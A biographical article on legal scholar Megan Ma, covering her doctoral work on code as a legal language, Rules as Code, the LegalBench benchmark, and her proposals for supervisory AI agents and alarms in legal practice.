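# Megan Ma: a career from computational law to legal AI research at Stanford

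## Who is Megan Ma, and what posts has she held?

Megan Ma is a legal scholar and the executive director of Stanford Law School's Legal Innovation through Frontier Technology Lab (liftlab), which studies how artificial intelligence (AI) is changing legal services. She has a doctorate in law from Sciences Po, a Paris university that specialises in the social sciences. Before liftlab, she helped run CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics.

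Ma trained as a scholar of legal language. She first studied whether program code could serve the same function as sentences in statutes and contracts. At the time, most people pursuing that idea planned to translate legal rules into code by hand, clause by clause. ChatGPT, a system that writes ordinary prose on request, came out in late 2022, soon after she finished her doctorate. She now studies how lawyers use such systems, which can work on a legal text without anyone first translating it into code.

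### Computational law, legal informatics and CodeX

Computational law is the study and practice of expressing legal rules so that a computer can apply them or reason with them. Some rules suit this well. If a library charges ten pence for each day a book is overdue, a computer can calculate the fine from the due date and the return date. A traffic law that tells drivers to keep to a reasonable speed for the conditions is harder, because somebody has to judge what speed was reasonable given the rain, the traffic and the bend in the road, and two careful people may disagree. Ma and Wilson (2021) point out in *The Legislative Recipe*, an article on machine-readable legislation, that words such as "reasonable" and "substantial" appear throughout the law, and that lawmakers often leave them vague on purpose.

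Rules without any such words can still be hard to program. Ma and Wilson retell a puzzle about the word "unless" from Layman E. Allen, an American scholar who had argued since the 1950s that lawyers should draft with the help of symbolic logic. Suppose a parking permit lapses on 1 June unless the holder renews it. On one reading, the rule means only that a holder who doesn't renew loses the permit. On a stronger reading, it also guarantees that a holder who renews will keep the permit, which matters to someone who renewed in May and then moved out of the district. An official would choose between these readings by looking at the rest of the scheme, but a programmer has to pick one before the program can run. Each such condition doubles the number of possible readings, so three give eight, the number Allen found in a short passage of the American Uniform Sales Act on when a seller may rescind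 a sale. Courts tended to adopt only one of the eight because other sections of the Act supplied the context.

McBride and Diver wrote *COHUBICOL Research Study on Computational Law* for a research project whose core thesis is that computational law could transform the way law exists, and the rule of law with it, once it enters mainstream legal practice.

Legal informatics is the wider field that applies computing and information science to law and legal work. It includes search engines for court judgments, even though they don't apply rules to anyone, and software that organizes the evidence in a large case. Roland Vogl, the executive director of CodeX, explained the reasoning in an interview with Legal Tech Monitor (2019): no legal system can function properly unless it manages information well, including information about the world, such as evidence of who did what and when.

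CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, is a research centre at Stanford Law School. Vogl, who co-founded it, described it to Victor Li of the *ABA Journal* as a network for people who want to use technology to improve the way the legal system works, and did not want it called a start-up incubator. Li gives 2008 as the founding year. The law school apparently uses an earlier date, since its *Roland Vogl* page lists a news report of CodeX's twentieth anniversary, which the school had celebrated by 2025. CodeX also holds a regular conference, FutureLaw, whose speaker biographies are the best evidence for the dates of Ma's early titles at Stanford.

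### Doctorate and teaching at Sciences Po

Ma's official Stanford biographies list no degree before her doctorate, and neither does *Megan MA*, her profile at Singapore Management University, where she has also held a post.

At Sciences Po she was both a doctoral student and a lecturer, teaching three courses: Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning, Legal Semantics, and Public Health Law and Policy. Only the first two are closely related to her research, and the third has no obvious link to her later posts. She was also a visiting PhD student at the University of Cambridge and at Harvard Law School, though her biographies give no dates for either visit.

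People who were building and using tools for encoding legal rules were reading Ma's work while she was still a PhD student. Her paper "Writing in Sign" appeared in the *MIT Computational Law Report*, an online publication on law and computing. In a public reply, *Responding to Ma's "Writing in Sign"*, another contributor to the same release, gauntlet173, introduced her as a PhD student and lecturer at Sciences Po. gauntlet173 called her description of one such tool, Blawx, very accurate apart from a couple of technical niceties, but objected to her analysis of what Blawx and a second tool, Ergo, could encode.

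In her thesis, *Story of a legal codex(t)*, she asks whether code can be a language for law. The French register of theses lists it under 2021, so her PhD is best dated to that year.

### From fellow to associate director at CodeX

Ma joined CodeX before she had finished her doctorate at Sciences Po. An undated biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, describes her as a residential fellow at CodeX who was still completing the degree. *Megan Ma*, Stanford Law School's speaker biography for the 2022 FutureLaw conference, gives her the same post and shows that she had the doctorate by then. Both biographies say, in the same words, that she worked on "the limits of legal expression", particularly how code might become the next legal language, with attention to linguistics, logic and aesthetic programming. Aesthetic programming is roughly the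 study of code as a form of writing with its own style and culture.

A year later, at the 2023 conference, Stanford Law School presented her as a fellow and as assistant director of both CodeX and the Stanford Program in Law, Science and Technology, where Vogl is also executive director. By then she was teaching computational law and insurance tech (the use of new technology in insurance) at the law school. Her research summary had changed slightly and now covered translating legal knowledge into code and what follows when humans and machines interact. Generative AI, which produces text or images, was not yet part of it.

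In a later conference biography, also undated, Stanford Law School gives her title as associate director of the same two bodies and lists the use of generative AI in legal applications first among her research interests, ahead of the translation of legal knowledge into code. She was therefore promoted after the 2023 conference and before the spring of 2025, when her next title appears. Biographies of this sort tend to lag behind the work they describe, so her publications are a better guide to when her interests changed.

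*When should lawyers step in?*, an interview with Ma on the website of the legal automation software company Josef, mentions her background working with the Canadian government on the regulation of self-driving cars, which none of these biographies include. It gives no dates or job title, and no other source confirms the work. Drawing on this experience in the interview, Ma said that when the people involved realised a perfect self-driving car was out of reach, they turned to building the best alarm system and the best way of handing control back to a human. She thinks designers of legal AI should do the same.

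### Executive director of liftlab

Stanford announced liftlab on 15 September 2025. *Stanford Law Unveils liftlab, a Groundbreaking AI Initiative* (Stanford Law School, 2025) names Julian Nyarko, a professor of law, as faculty director and Ma as executive director. In American universities, a lab's faculty director is normally a professor who is responsible for its research, while an executive director runs it from day to day.

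Ma was executive director of liftlab before the public launch. In May 2025, the heading of The Burton Awards' *Megan Ma* page, which lists her as chair of the awards' committee on technology in law, already gave her title as "Executive Director" of liftlab, but the text below still called her associate director of CodeX. Someone had evidently updated only the heading, which suggests she changed jobs around that spring or a little before.

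She did not cut her ties with CodeX when she changed jobs. Stanford continued to list her in 2026 as a CodeX research fellow, alongside the liftlab post. This overlap makes it easy to get her title wrong, because three neighbouring bodies at the law school each have an executive director:

| Body | What it is | Executive director |
|---|---|---|
| CodeX | Research centre for legal informatics | Roland Vogl |
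| liftlab | Research lab on AI in legal services | Megan Ma |
| Stanford Law AI Initiative | Hub that coordinates AI work across the law school | Irene Liu |

Ma's highest titles at CodeX were assistant and then associate director. In July 2026 Stanford Law School still listed Vogl as the centre's executive director and the computer scientist Michael Genesereth as its research director. Ma's role is now more likely to be confused with one at the AI Initiative, because liftlab is part of the Initiative and Nyarko is both the lab's faculty director and a co-chair of the Initiative. The Initiative has a separate executive director, Liu, who previously worked as a company lawyer and advised the state Senate. The legal news service Law360 covered the appointment in *Stanford Law School Names Executive Director Of AI Initiative*.

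### Editorial and advisory posts

Ma's longest-running post outside Stanford is as managing editor of the *MIT Computational Law Report*. She took the job before she finished her PhD and still had it in 2026. She later became editor-in-chief of the academic journal *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, a post she held by May 2025. As a doctoral student, she was also a research affiliate of Singapore Management University's Centre for Computational Law. Her more recent biographies list her as a senior research affiliate of the university's Centre for Digital Law.

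Her advisory work covers both business and legal practice. She advises PearX for AI, a programme for young AI companies at the venture capital firm Pear VC. Pear VC's *Megan Ma* page lists her under her old title, assistant director of CodeX, so the connection probably dates from about 2023.

In 2026 she took on more work in dispute resolution. In February her Stanford Law School profile listed only her editorial, Singapore and PearX posts. By May it also listed a seat on the board of directors of the International Institute for Conflict Prevention & Resolution (CPR), which promotes alternatives to litigation, and the co-chairship of an International Chamber of Commerce task force on AI. CPR Institute's *Megan Ma* instead lists her as a council member. She may hold both positions, or one description may be out of date.

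The same revision changed the description of her research. In February, the profile paired generative AI with "the translation of legal knowledge to code". In May, Stanford dropped the phrase about code and described her research as the use of generative AI in legal practice, with recent work on the future of legal education and training. She was still teaching computational law, by then in Stanford's Department of Computer Science as well as at the law school.

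### Her position in late 2026

The evidence for Ma's present title is some months old. Stanford Law School's *Megan Ma* profile listed her as executive director of liftlab in May 2026. Global Arbitration Review's *Megan Ma*, a speaker biography for a 2026 event, gives the same title. But in late October 2026, the lab's own page, Stanford Law School's *Legal Innovation through Frontier Technology Lab (liftlab)*, listed only Nyarko under "Leadership".

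The available evidence suggests that Ma is still liftlab's executive director. No announcement or news report that she has left has come to light. Her absence under that heading doesn't establish that she has left, because a lab may choose to list only its professor there, and such pages are often incomplete.

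## Can law be written in code? Her doctoral and early research

In her doctoral thesis, Ma asked whether law depends on a natural language, such as English or French, to function, and whether it could be written in code instead.

In the abstract of *Story of a legal codex(t)*, Ma begins with how new legal technologies had challenged the belief that law can't be measured, largely in the hope of opening up knowledge that lawyers had kept to themselves. She suggests that law has always had a measure in its words. She then considers how digital technology made people doubt that words were the best way to convey legal concepts. Finally, she tests code against what law requires of a language. The abstract doesn't give her answer, but in her articles from 2020 and 2021 she accepted that code could express some rules and doubted that it left enough room for interpretation.

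### Computable contracts

A computable contract has terms that software can interpret or carry out, in whole or in part. In *The Law's New Language?*, Ma (2020) takes an example from the legal scholar Harry Surden, in which a contract gives someone an option to buy something that lapses after 18 January 2015. Surden replaces the sentence stating this deadline with a data record, `Option_Expiration_Date: 01/18/2015`. A computer can compare that record with the current date and automatically reject a late purchase.

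This works unless the parties dispute the date. Suppose the buyer sends notice from California on the evening of 18 January to a seller in London, where it is already the 19th. The record doesn't settle whose date counts. A judge could look at the rest of the contract and the parties' past dealings. Ma objects that contracts written as data have no means for interpretation, and she notes that Surden concedes this, since he meant them only for communication.

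In the same article, she criticises the "micro-directive", an idea from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett. Lawmakers would set only a general aim, such as safe roads, and machines would turn it into an exact instruction for each situation. A traffic light is a simple example, because a driver can obey a red light without interpreting a statute. Ma argues that somebody must interpret the general aim before anyone can turn it into instructions, so the value judgements remain even though the citizen sees only a command.

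She nevertheless thought that code was already becoming a legal language. She cited "Coin-Operated Capitalism", a study of contracts translated into code, as a sign that the new form was thriving. The study is odd evidence for this, since by her own description it focused on the code's failures to reflect what the contracts had promised.

### "Writing in Sign" and the reply from Blawx's author

In "Writing in Sign: Code as the Next Contract Language?", published in August 2020, Ma looked at tools including Ergo and Blawx.

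Ergo is a programming language for the logic of contracts. It belongs to the Accord Project, a toolkit for agreements that both people and computers can read. According to *Ergo* (2021), one component of the toolkit connects the variables in a contract's prose to a data model, and Ergo uses those variables to work out the contract's consequences. For example, if a clause gives the buyer a 5% discount for each week of delay, its wording stays in the contract and Ergo calculates the discount.

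Blawx is a free web application for encoding rules of any kind. Its creator, the lawyer Jason Morris (2020), explains it in *Blawx* with the game rock, paper, scissors. The user first sets out a vocabulary in which a game has players, each player throws a sign, and some signs beat others. The user next adds the rule that the winner is the player whose sign beats the other player's, and can then enter the facts of a particular game and ask who won. The parts of the program look like jigsaw pieces on screen, and a piece won't fit where it makes no grammatical sense.

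Ma examined code samples from both tools and asked how well they could express contract clauses. Her main criticism was that encoding "reduces" a contract to whatever the programmer has chosen to model. She also found the code hard to interpret, and worried about how the differences between code and prose would affect people's understanding of their own contracts.

The contributor who replied to her as gauntlet173 was Morris himself. He praised her description of Blawx, commended her for contacting him to discuss the subject, and said the conversation had improved his understanding of her paper. His first complaint was that the samples she analysed weren't attempts to encode the clauses, because an ellipsis hid the relevant part of the Ergo code and the Blawx sample left it out. He added that this did little damage to the rest of the paper, because her critique would have been just as well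 founded if she had looked at the right code.

He had two objections to the critique itself. First, the parts of a contract that a programmer leaves out of the code are still in the prose, so the contract shrinks only if the code replaces the text altogether, which he considered rare. Second, people can understand code without reading it. Someone who wants to know what happens if the widgets arrive three days late can ask the program, much as people learn what a browser's back button does by pressing it.

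The first objection is right about tools such as Ergo, which keep the prose alongside the code. *zk-Agreements* (2025), a later proposal for automating confidential agreements that uses Ergo, follows the same design. It defines a computable legal contract as the combination of the natural-language text, the logic extracted from it, a data model for its parameters, and an environment that links real events to the state of the contract.

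But keeping the text doesn't settle what happens when it conflicts with the code. Suppose the prose excuses a delay caused by a flood, but the programmer left that exception out. If the software deducts the discount anyway, the seller still has a good legal claim but has to recover the money. Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, calls such conflicts one of the most vexing problems in drafting these contracts. Ma's worry about reduction therefore still applies in a weaker form, because it matters which version takes effect first and who has to sue.

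Morris's point about testing is less convincing, partly because he complained in his own paper on Blawx that testing ordinary legal software by using it is slow and expensive and covers only one set of facts at a time. He recommended keeping the legal rules separate so that an expert could read them. A party to a contract has the same difficulty. Someone who asks about a three-day delay won't discover the missing flood exception unless they also think to ask about floods. Testing also shows only what the program does, which may not be what the parties agreed. Morris accepted that courts would have to decide how to treat evidence that the parties had meant something different from the code.

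### Rules as Code and *The Legislative Recipe*

After studying this problem in contracts, Ma turned to statutes in a 2021 article with Bryan Wilson, then editor-in-chief of the *MIT Computational Law Report*. The article examined Rules as Code, the effort to publish legislation in a form that machines can execute, alongside or in place of ordinary text.

Morris traces the recent movement to New Zealand's Service Innovation Lab, where a team led by Pia Andrews brought programmers into mock legislative drafting. The participants agreed on a design for a law, then wrote it in English and in code at the same time. This exposed gaps the drafters hadn't noticed. Even for a familiar term like "week", a programmer has to ask which day it starts on and whether it can run from December into January.

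Ma and Wilson think such methods help with accidental gaps, like Allen's two readings of "unless", but not with deliberate vagueness, a distinction Allen avoided. They therefore prefer to use his symbolic logic to check how clear a draft is, and doubt that it can cure ambiguity in general.

The article's subtitle, "Syntax for Machine-Readable Legislation", suggests that it proposes a syntax. It doesn't. Ma and Wilson compare existing approaches and ask what each one can represent:

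| Approach | What it does with a legal text | Difficulty, according to Ma and Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| Allen's symbolic logic | Breaks a provision into parts and states the logical links between them | Doesn't deal with deliberate vagueness |
| Akoma Ntoso | Labels the text's structure, sources and possible interpretations | Takes slow manual work by lawyers who know XML, a labelling language |
| OpenFisca | Turns rules into calculations | Suits rules that work like arithmetic |
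| DataLex | Draws conclusions from a series of if-then rules | Can test whether reasoning is valid, but can't establish that every statement in it is true |
| Catala | Has a lawyer and a programmer translate tax and benefits law together, line by line | Suits only rules about quantities |

Akoma Ntoso, which grew out of a United Nations project for African parliaments, preserves the most of the original law. It leaves the wording in place and can record that a passage has two valid interpretations. But converting a statute takes eight steps, starting with a legal analysis that experts usually do on paper. Few legislatures had adopted Akoma Ntoso.

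New South Wales provided the most prominent working example of Rules as Code. In 2020 the state government published its rules on community gaming, which cover raffles and similar games, both as ordinary text and as code. An online questionnaire tells organisers whether they may hold a game and whether they need a permit. Ma and Wilson completed it for a registered club that holds a promotional raffle with gross proceeds of $3,000, spends $200 on prizes and offers no cash. They concluded that the content behind the questions was essentially arithmetic.

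That is true of the sums of money, but the organisers also have to state on the form whether they held the raffle "for patronage", roughly to bring in customers. A club might want to pay for a new roof and also fill its bar on a quiet Tuesday. The club still has to judge whether to answer yes or no before the program starts, and the program then treats that answer as a fact.

Grimmelmann, who is much more enthusiastic about programming languages for law, sets similar limits. He thinks they work best where the law uses definite rules, the people involved value clarity, and the same structures recur. But he finds many such areas, including wills, property transfers and intellectual property licensing. Ma and Wilson call the suitable cases narrow, perhaps because they were looking mainly at legislation.

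### The legal status of code, and a rule with two readings

Ma and Wilson then ask what legal status the code should have. It could be just a coded copy of the statute, a second version with equal authority, or an official model from which companies build their own software. COHUBICOL places Rules as Code systems on a spectrum by how far they move from text-based law towards code-driven law. A 2021 New Zealand report, which Ma and Wilson discuss at length, recommended that code stay subordinate to legislation. It argued on constitutional grounds that courts, which interpret statutes and check them for inconsistency, can't do that job properly if the law itself is a program that leaves them little to interpret.

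Canada already has statutes with two equally authoritative versions, one in English and one in French. Ma and Wilson borrow a one-line rule from Michael Wood's study of Canadian drafting: "The report shall include any document specified in the schedule." The drafter may well mean every document on the list, but a reader could take it to mean that any one of them will do. In French, the drafter has to choose between *les documents* (the documents) and *l'un des documents* (one of the documents).

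A programmer has to make the same choice. Ma and Wilson don't encode the rule, but either reading takes only a line. Suppose the schedule lists an audit, a budget and a map:

- Reading 1: the report complies if it contains the audit AND the budget AND the map.
- Reading 2: the report complies if it contains the audit OR the budget OR the map.

A report could contain any of eight combinations of these documents, including none. Both programs accept a report with all three and reject a report with none, but they disagree about the other six combinations. They also disagree when the schedule is empty, because the first program then accepts every report, since nothing is missing, and the second rejects every report, since no report can contain a listed document.

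Either program captures the list and the duty precisely and applies them the same way every time, but it loses the other reading and any means of choosing between the two. A court could choose by asking what the report was for or by comparing the French text. If the code had equal authority with the English, the court would instead face two official versions of one rule that might contradict each other in most possible cases.

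Ma and Wilson explain such problems through pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context and intention affect meaning. In "Jane is speaking with Joanne. She is a legal scholar", a reader can't tell who the scholar is from grammar and a dictionary alone. Ma and Wilson argue that work on legal code had concentrated on syntax and word meaning and neglected pragmatics. Ambiguity can also help legislators agree on a compromise whose meaning the courts can work out later, so removing it might stop some laws from passing.

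Code needs context too. Ma and Wilson make this point by drawing on Mark Marino, who studies code as a cultural text. Grimmelmann (2023), working from computer science, similarly concludes that meaning in programming languages depends on the conventions of a technical community, though in a different way from meaning in natural languages.

They conclude that a perfect encoding of a legal rule is far-fetched, and that a better aim is to extract meaning from statutes more consistently. A suitable language would need to have a logical structure, keep track of changes over time, and define what its terms refer to, but they don't say how to build one. They also see promise in the Regulatory Genome Project at Cambridge, in which experts label financial regulations to train a machine-learning model, without first turning the rules into code.

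### Comparing translations by language models

Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language, can now easily translate a statute into a logical structure in one step. It is harder to tell whether two such translations amount to the same law. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) cites *The Legislative Recipe* on syntax, but compares translations by the decisions that follow from them.

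They gave ten provisions of EU law to nine leading models and asked each for a decision tree, with yes-or-no conditions joined by operators such as AND and OR. Claude Opus 4.6 matched conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. For each pair of trees, a solver (a program that finds inputs that make a logical formula true) searched for every combination of shared conditions on which the two trees gave opposite results. Claude then turned a selection of these combinations into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

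Vernie and Grabmair illustrate the method with an invented rule on personal data. An organisation may keep data if it has a legal basis (b), but must delete it if the retention period has expired (p) and/or the person has asked for erasure (e). The text leaves open whether one ground is enough. The two readings are:

- A, where either ground is enough: keep the data if b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e).
- B, where both grounds are necessary: keep the data if b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e).

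Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The formulas disagree exactly when there is a legal basis and only one ground for deletion applies. In one resulting story, a hospital's retention period ended last month and the patient has made no request. Under A the hospital must delete the records, but under B it may keep them. This is the same difficulty as with "any document", except that here software found the cases where the readings differ.

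The nine models produced 90 trees, which makes 360 pairs. In 304 of those pairs, the trees had enough in common for a useful comparison, and only about half of these pairs were logically equivalent. Trees with similar structures did not reliably give similar results, as the correlation between how much two trees overlapped and how many disagreements the solver found was only 0.09. A single pair could have tens of thousands of distinct patterns of disagreement, although these counts don't measure how often such facts would arise in real life.

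Some disagreements came from uncertainty in the law itself. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, but has an exception that mentions law enforcement. In one story, a company sells such a system to the police. Under four models' trees, this was illegal, and under four it was legal, depending on whether the police exception also required the data to have been lawfully acquired. The European Commission and civil-society groups also read this clause differently.

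Other disagreements were plain mistakes. Under EU consumer law, a contract term can count as "not individually negotiated" if the supplier drafted it in advance, and a supplier who claims otherwise has to prove it. Kimi K2.5's translation required both advance drafting and a failure of proof, which made the protection too narrow. Comparing translations exposed the error because other models had got the rule right. A mistake shared by all the models would have gone unnoticed. Vernie and Grabmair say their method can show where translations differ but not which one is correct.

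This kind of search partly solves a problem with Morris's advice to test a contract by asking it questions, since the solver can find cases that nobody would have thought to ask about. The search still depends on a language model to match the conditions correctly, and Vernie and Grabmair noticed that the model missed some matches.

According to Vernie and Grabmair, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents encode the EU's data protection law and found that most failures came from choices about what to include and at what level of detail, rather than from faulty logic. Ma made a similar complaint in 2020, that encoding reduces a contract to what the programmer has chosen to model, though in the 2026 study the AI agents made the choices.

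Vernie and Grabmair also gave their models only the text of a single article, without the definitions elsewhere in the law, the official guidelines or any court decisions, all of which a lawyer would normally consult. Ma and Wilson had warned in 2021 against treating a legal text as if it stood alone. It isn't yet clear how many of the disagreements would disappear if the models were given the rest of the law.

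## How did her work turn to generative AI in legal practice?

In 2022 and 2023, Ma's official research descriptions were still about turning law into code. By October 2024, her podcast speaker page on Legal Talk Network, *Dr. Megan Ma*, listed generative AI in legal applications first and turning law into code second.

Her publications turned to generative AI about a year earlier. In August 2023 she co-authored LegalBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for large language models. In January 2024 she co-wrote an article on AI agents, systems that make choices as they carry out a task over several steps. *Artificial Intelligence in the Legal Field*, a 2024 study of law students' opinions, cites a white paper from the same year in which Ma and others surveyed generative AI in law.

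### Her reasons for the change

Ma gave some of her reasons in a 2024 interview, Legal Talk Network's *Fresh Voices on Legal Tech with Megan Ma*. Before large language models, she said, people who wanted to automate law had to use programming or other formal languages, which have no exact equivalent for some of what lawyers write. Language models take instructions in ordinary words. She said her background in linguistics, particularly in how meaning forms, probably still influences how she thinks about prompting them.

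She went further in *Dr. Megan Ma On The Future of AI in Legal*, an undated podcast from Eudia, a company that sells legal AI. Expert systems, which follow rules written by specialists, were precise but could cover only very narrow areas. Contract playbooks, which set out a firm's standard positions, required senior lawyers to explain decisions they made almost automatically. Ma thinks language models can learn this unspoken knowledge from a few examples. If a partner has softened the same indemnity clause in ten contracts, a model might infer that the partner prefers the softer version.

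This partly addresses her 2020 complaint about encoding contracts, since the rules no longer have to be chosen by hand, although someone still has to decide which documents to give the model.

Her other reason was concern about where future lawyers would come from. She told Legal Talk Network that as she explored uses for the new models, she came to see this as the most important question. Companies were selling AI tools as if they were junior lawyers, and she wondered what would be left for her students.

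### LegalBench

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) tested which kinds of legal reasoning language models could do. Earlier tests had mostly used bar exams, which don't closely resemble legal work, or had treated every task involving a legal text as the same skill. The project published a call for tasks in August 2022 and collected 162 from 36 sources. Some came from existing datasets, some from legal scholars' unpublished research data, and the rest were new.

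Ma is one of the benchmark's 40 authors. The people who contributed tasks became authors, so she probably supplied or helped to prepare at least one, but Guha and colleagues' account of how they built it doesn't list who contributed each task.

The tasks test six kinds of reasoning. Four come from a method that American law schools teach, in which a student identifies the issue, states the rule, applies it to the facts and reaches a conclusion. GPT-4, the strongest of the 20 models in the study, scored as follows:

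| Kind of reasoning | Example of a task | GPT-4's average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Decide whether a post on a legal advice forum is about welfare benefits | 82.9 |
| Rule-recall | Name the four requirements for a class action in US federal courts | 59.2 |
| Rule-conclusion | Decide whether the law on sales of goods governs a contract for a bicycle | 89.9 |
| Rule-application | Explain how the rule leads to that result | 82.2 for correctness, 79.7 for analysis |
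| Interpretation | Decide whether a clause lets one party audit the other | 75.2 |
| Rhetorical understanding | Decide whether a sentence in a judgment defines a term | 79.4 |

In most tasks, the model chooses from a few fixed answers. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's success rates for each correct answer. If 90 of 100 clauses contain no right to an audit, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the average of 100% on those clauses and 0% on the other 10.

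A human with legal training had to grade the explanations, marking correctness and analysis separately. An answer that says only that sales law governs the bicycle contract is correct but contains no analysis, because it doesn't say that a bicycle is a movable good.

GPT-4 was weakest at recalling rules. Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, nearly matched it there and beat it on three of the five tasks. In problems about whether a claim was large enough for a federal court, models sometimes made the elementary mistake of writing that $50,000 was more than $75,000.

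LegalBench has several limits, which Guha and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly three-quarters of the tasks are about interpretation, most of the law is American, and the texts are short because early models could read only a few pages at once. Each task tests one step of reasoning, whereas a lawyer has to get every step right on the same facts. Every question has an objectively correct answer, so the benchmark can't measure work on which competent lawyers disagree. Ma later worked with Nyarko on that problem, in a study where 12 lawyers agreed that a set of contracts was bad but disagreed about why.

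The 2023 scores are a poor guide to current models. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions on contract law, then graded answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Newer benchmarks set longer tasks. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reliably carry out legal research from start to finish, and the legal AI company Harvey introduced a benchmark for agents in May 2026.

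In an article quoted in Stanford Law School's *Law, Disrupted*, Guha, Nyarko, their colleague Daniel Ho and others write that there is little public information about how well commonly used legal AI systems perform. Testing these systems is expensive because lawyers have to check the answers, and vendors often don't publish their data.

### What AI agents can learn from lawyers

In The Geek in Review's August 2024 interview *Training AI to Mentor Like a Partner*, Ma said that people had first used language models for specific tasks, whereas agents work towards goals. A lawyer might ask a chatbot to shorten a clause, but ask an agent to get the deal signed and let it work out the steps. She added that many agents couldn't yet handle a goal as abstract as getting the client the best deal.

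Two months later she told Legal Talk Network that senior lawyers also give instructions badly. One partner had compared the problem to asking his children to mow the lawn when he also wanted them to rake up the leaves and put the mower away. Junior lawyers learn over several years what a particular partner means. Ma's group had found that o1, then a new OpenAI model, was somewhat better at inferring what such instructions leave out. Legal agents have developed quickly since then, and Stanford Law School credits new versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with making them much easier to build in 2025.

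Ma's main criticism of legal AI tools was that developers had trained them on the product of legal work and not on the process. A finished contract doesn't show why a lawyer changed a clause, which might be because of a client's email or a bad experience on another deal. While still at CodeX, she said on *Pioneers and Pathfinders*, a podcast from the law firm Seyfarth, that the technology therefore couldn't think like a lawyer.

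The professors' blind grading is some evidence against her view. If models can write legal analysis that professors prefer to their colleagues', they may need less access to lawyers' private reasoning than she supposed. But the questions were about general contract law, which a model can learn from published cases and textbooks. It can't learn from them why a particular client refused a particular clause.

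### AI agents that supervise lawyers

Ma's most detailed proposal on professional responsibility is *A Supervisory AI Agent Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI* (2024), an article she wrote with John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which sells AI for regulatory compliance. Ma and Nay begin with the American lawyer who became notorious for using ChatGPT to draft a brief, and argue that lawyers' existing duties largely cover such conduct. California's state bar had issued practical guidance on generative AI in November 2023, but lawyers still lacked a way to apply it in their daily work.

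Ma and Nay want a warning system for lawyers based on the alarms in self-driving cars, Ma's usual model for legal AI. It would include continuous monitoring, an alert when something looks wrong, and clear guidelines for the person who has to check it. Ma told Legal Talk Network that even an alarm's sound matters, because a loud bell can startle a driver into causing an accident.

They illustrate this with a chatbot that answers questions about one area of regulation. Separate supervisory agents watch the conversation:

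- If a question falls outside the chatbot's subject, an agent sends the question and the draft answer to a human lawyer.
- If a message looks like a malicious attack, another agent ends the conversation.
- If an agent is at least moderately confident that someone has entered personal data, it also ends the conversation.

The interface also labels each message as human or AI, which Ma and Nay connect with a lawyer's duty to tell clients about the use of AI.

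Six months later, *Supervisory AI Agents for Legal Professional Rules of Conduct* (July 2024), by Ma and CodeX collaborator Campbell Hutcheson, described a prototype that monitors the lawyer more closely. The client first chooses how the lawyer may use generative AI and the client's data. A small model then checks for conduct that may break those conditions. The planned version would run locally, keep confidential material from reaching an outside AI tool, and refer it to a human lawyer. Ma and Hutcheson hoped to release the prototype as open source and suggested a browser plug-in for lawyers who use AI outside their firm's approved systems.

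Neither article gives error rates, which matter a great deal for an alarm. Suppose a firm's lawyers send 10,000 prompts a day, of which 20 contain client secrets. An alarm that catches 95% of the secrets and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless prompts would catch 19 secrets, miss one, and raise about 200 false alerts each day. Fewer than one alert in ten would be real, so lawyers might start to dismiss alerts without reading them.

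Some evidence suggests that AI is bad at checking legal work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes a test in which language models took a written exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal and GPT-4o marked their answers. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave much higher marks than the human examiners and overlooked many weaknesses that they found. This is a serious objection to using AI to judge whether legal advice is sound, although GPT-4o is now an old model. The objection is weaker for Ma and Nay's agents, which answer narrower questions, such as whether a message contains personal data, and leave difficult decisions to a lawyer.

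Relying on the lawyer also has problems. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that people can supervise an AI agent only if they know what it can do, can see what it is doing, can control it, and can step in early enough. Otherwise they become "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures others caused. An alarm would help lawyers see problems and react in time, but it wouldn't give an overworked associate more time to check an answer, or the authority to stop using a tool the firm has bought.

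The lawyer would remain responsible in any case. ACC Docket's *GenAI and the In-house Counsel's Duty of Supervision* applies the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.3(b) to AI. The rule requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that non-lawyers under their direct supervision act in keeping with the lawyers' duties. A record of alerts might help a lawyer prove such efforts, but it might also show that the lawyer ignored a warning.

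Others have since developed similar ideas. O'Grady and O'Grady (2025), a law professor and a legal technology founder, propose using AI agents for the work of a law firm's ethics counsel, the lawyer who advises colleagues on their professional duties.

### Hallucination and reliability

Ma told Eudia that hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, was "a red herring". She argued that nobody should expect these models to be completely accurate or to give the same answer every time, and that people who understand this will choose more suitable tasks for them, such as role-play and working out a strategy. She recommended a "division of machine labor", with work that demands complete accuracy going to expert systems, which always give the same response.

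However, a system that always gives the same response can still be wrong, as the two conflicting programs for the "any document" rule show. Ma's earlier work on legal code therefore gives good reason to doubt part of her advice. Her point about choosing suitable tasks is stronger, although many lawyers want AI for research and drafting, where a single invented case can do real harm.

She is more cautious about how readily people trust AI. In the Seyfarth podcast she recalled a company that had advertised its medical software in about 2017 as more accurate than an experienced doctor, and said she would still have wanted a second opinion. She worried that chatbots are so easy to talk to that people may treat their answers as truth, which she called the "fallacy of the Oracle".

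### Training junior lawyers

In September 2025, the Stanford Report article *Stanford researchers use AI to push the boundaries of what's possible* quoted Ma as saying that legal AI should be "centered on building human talent", by which she meant lawyers' judgment and knowledge of their field. She wanted a profession in which "technology apprentices to the profession rather than the profession apprenticing to the tool".

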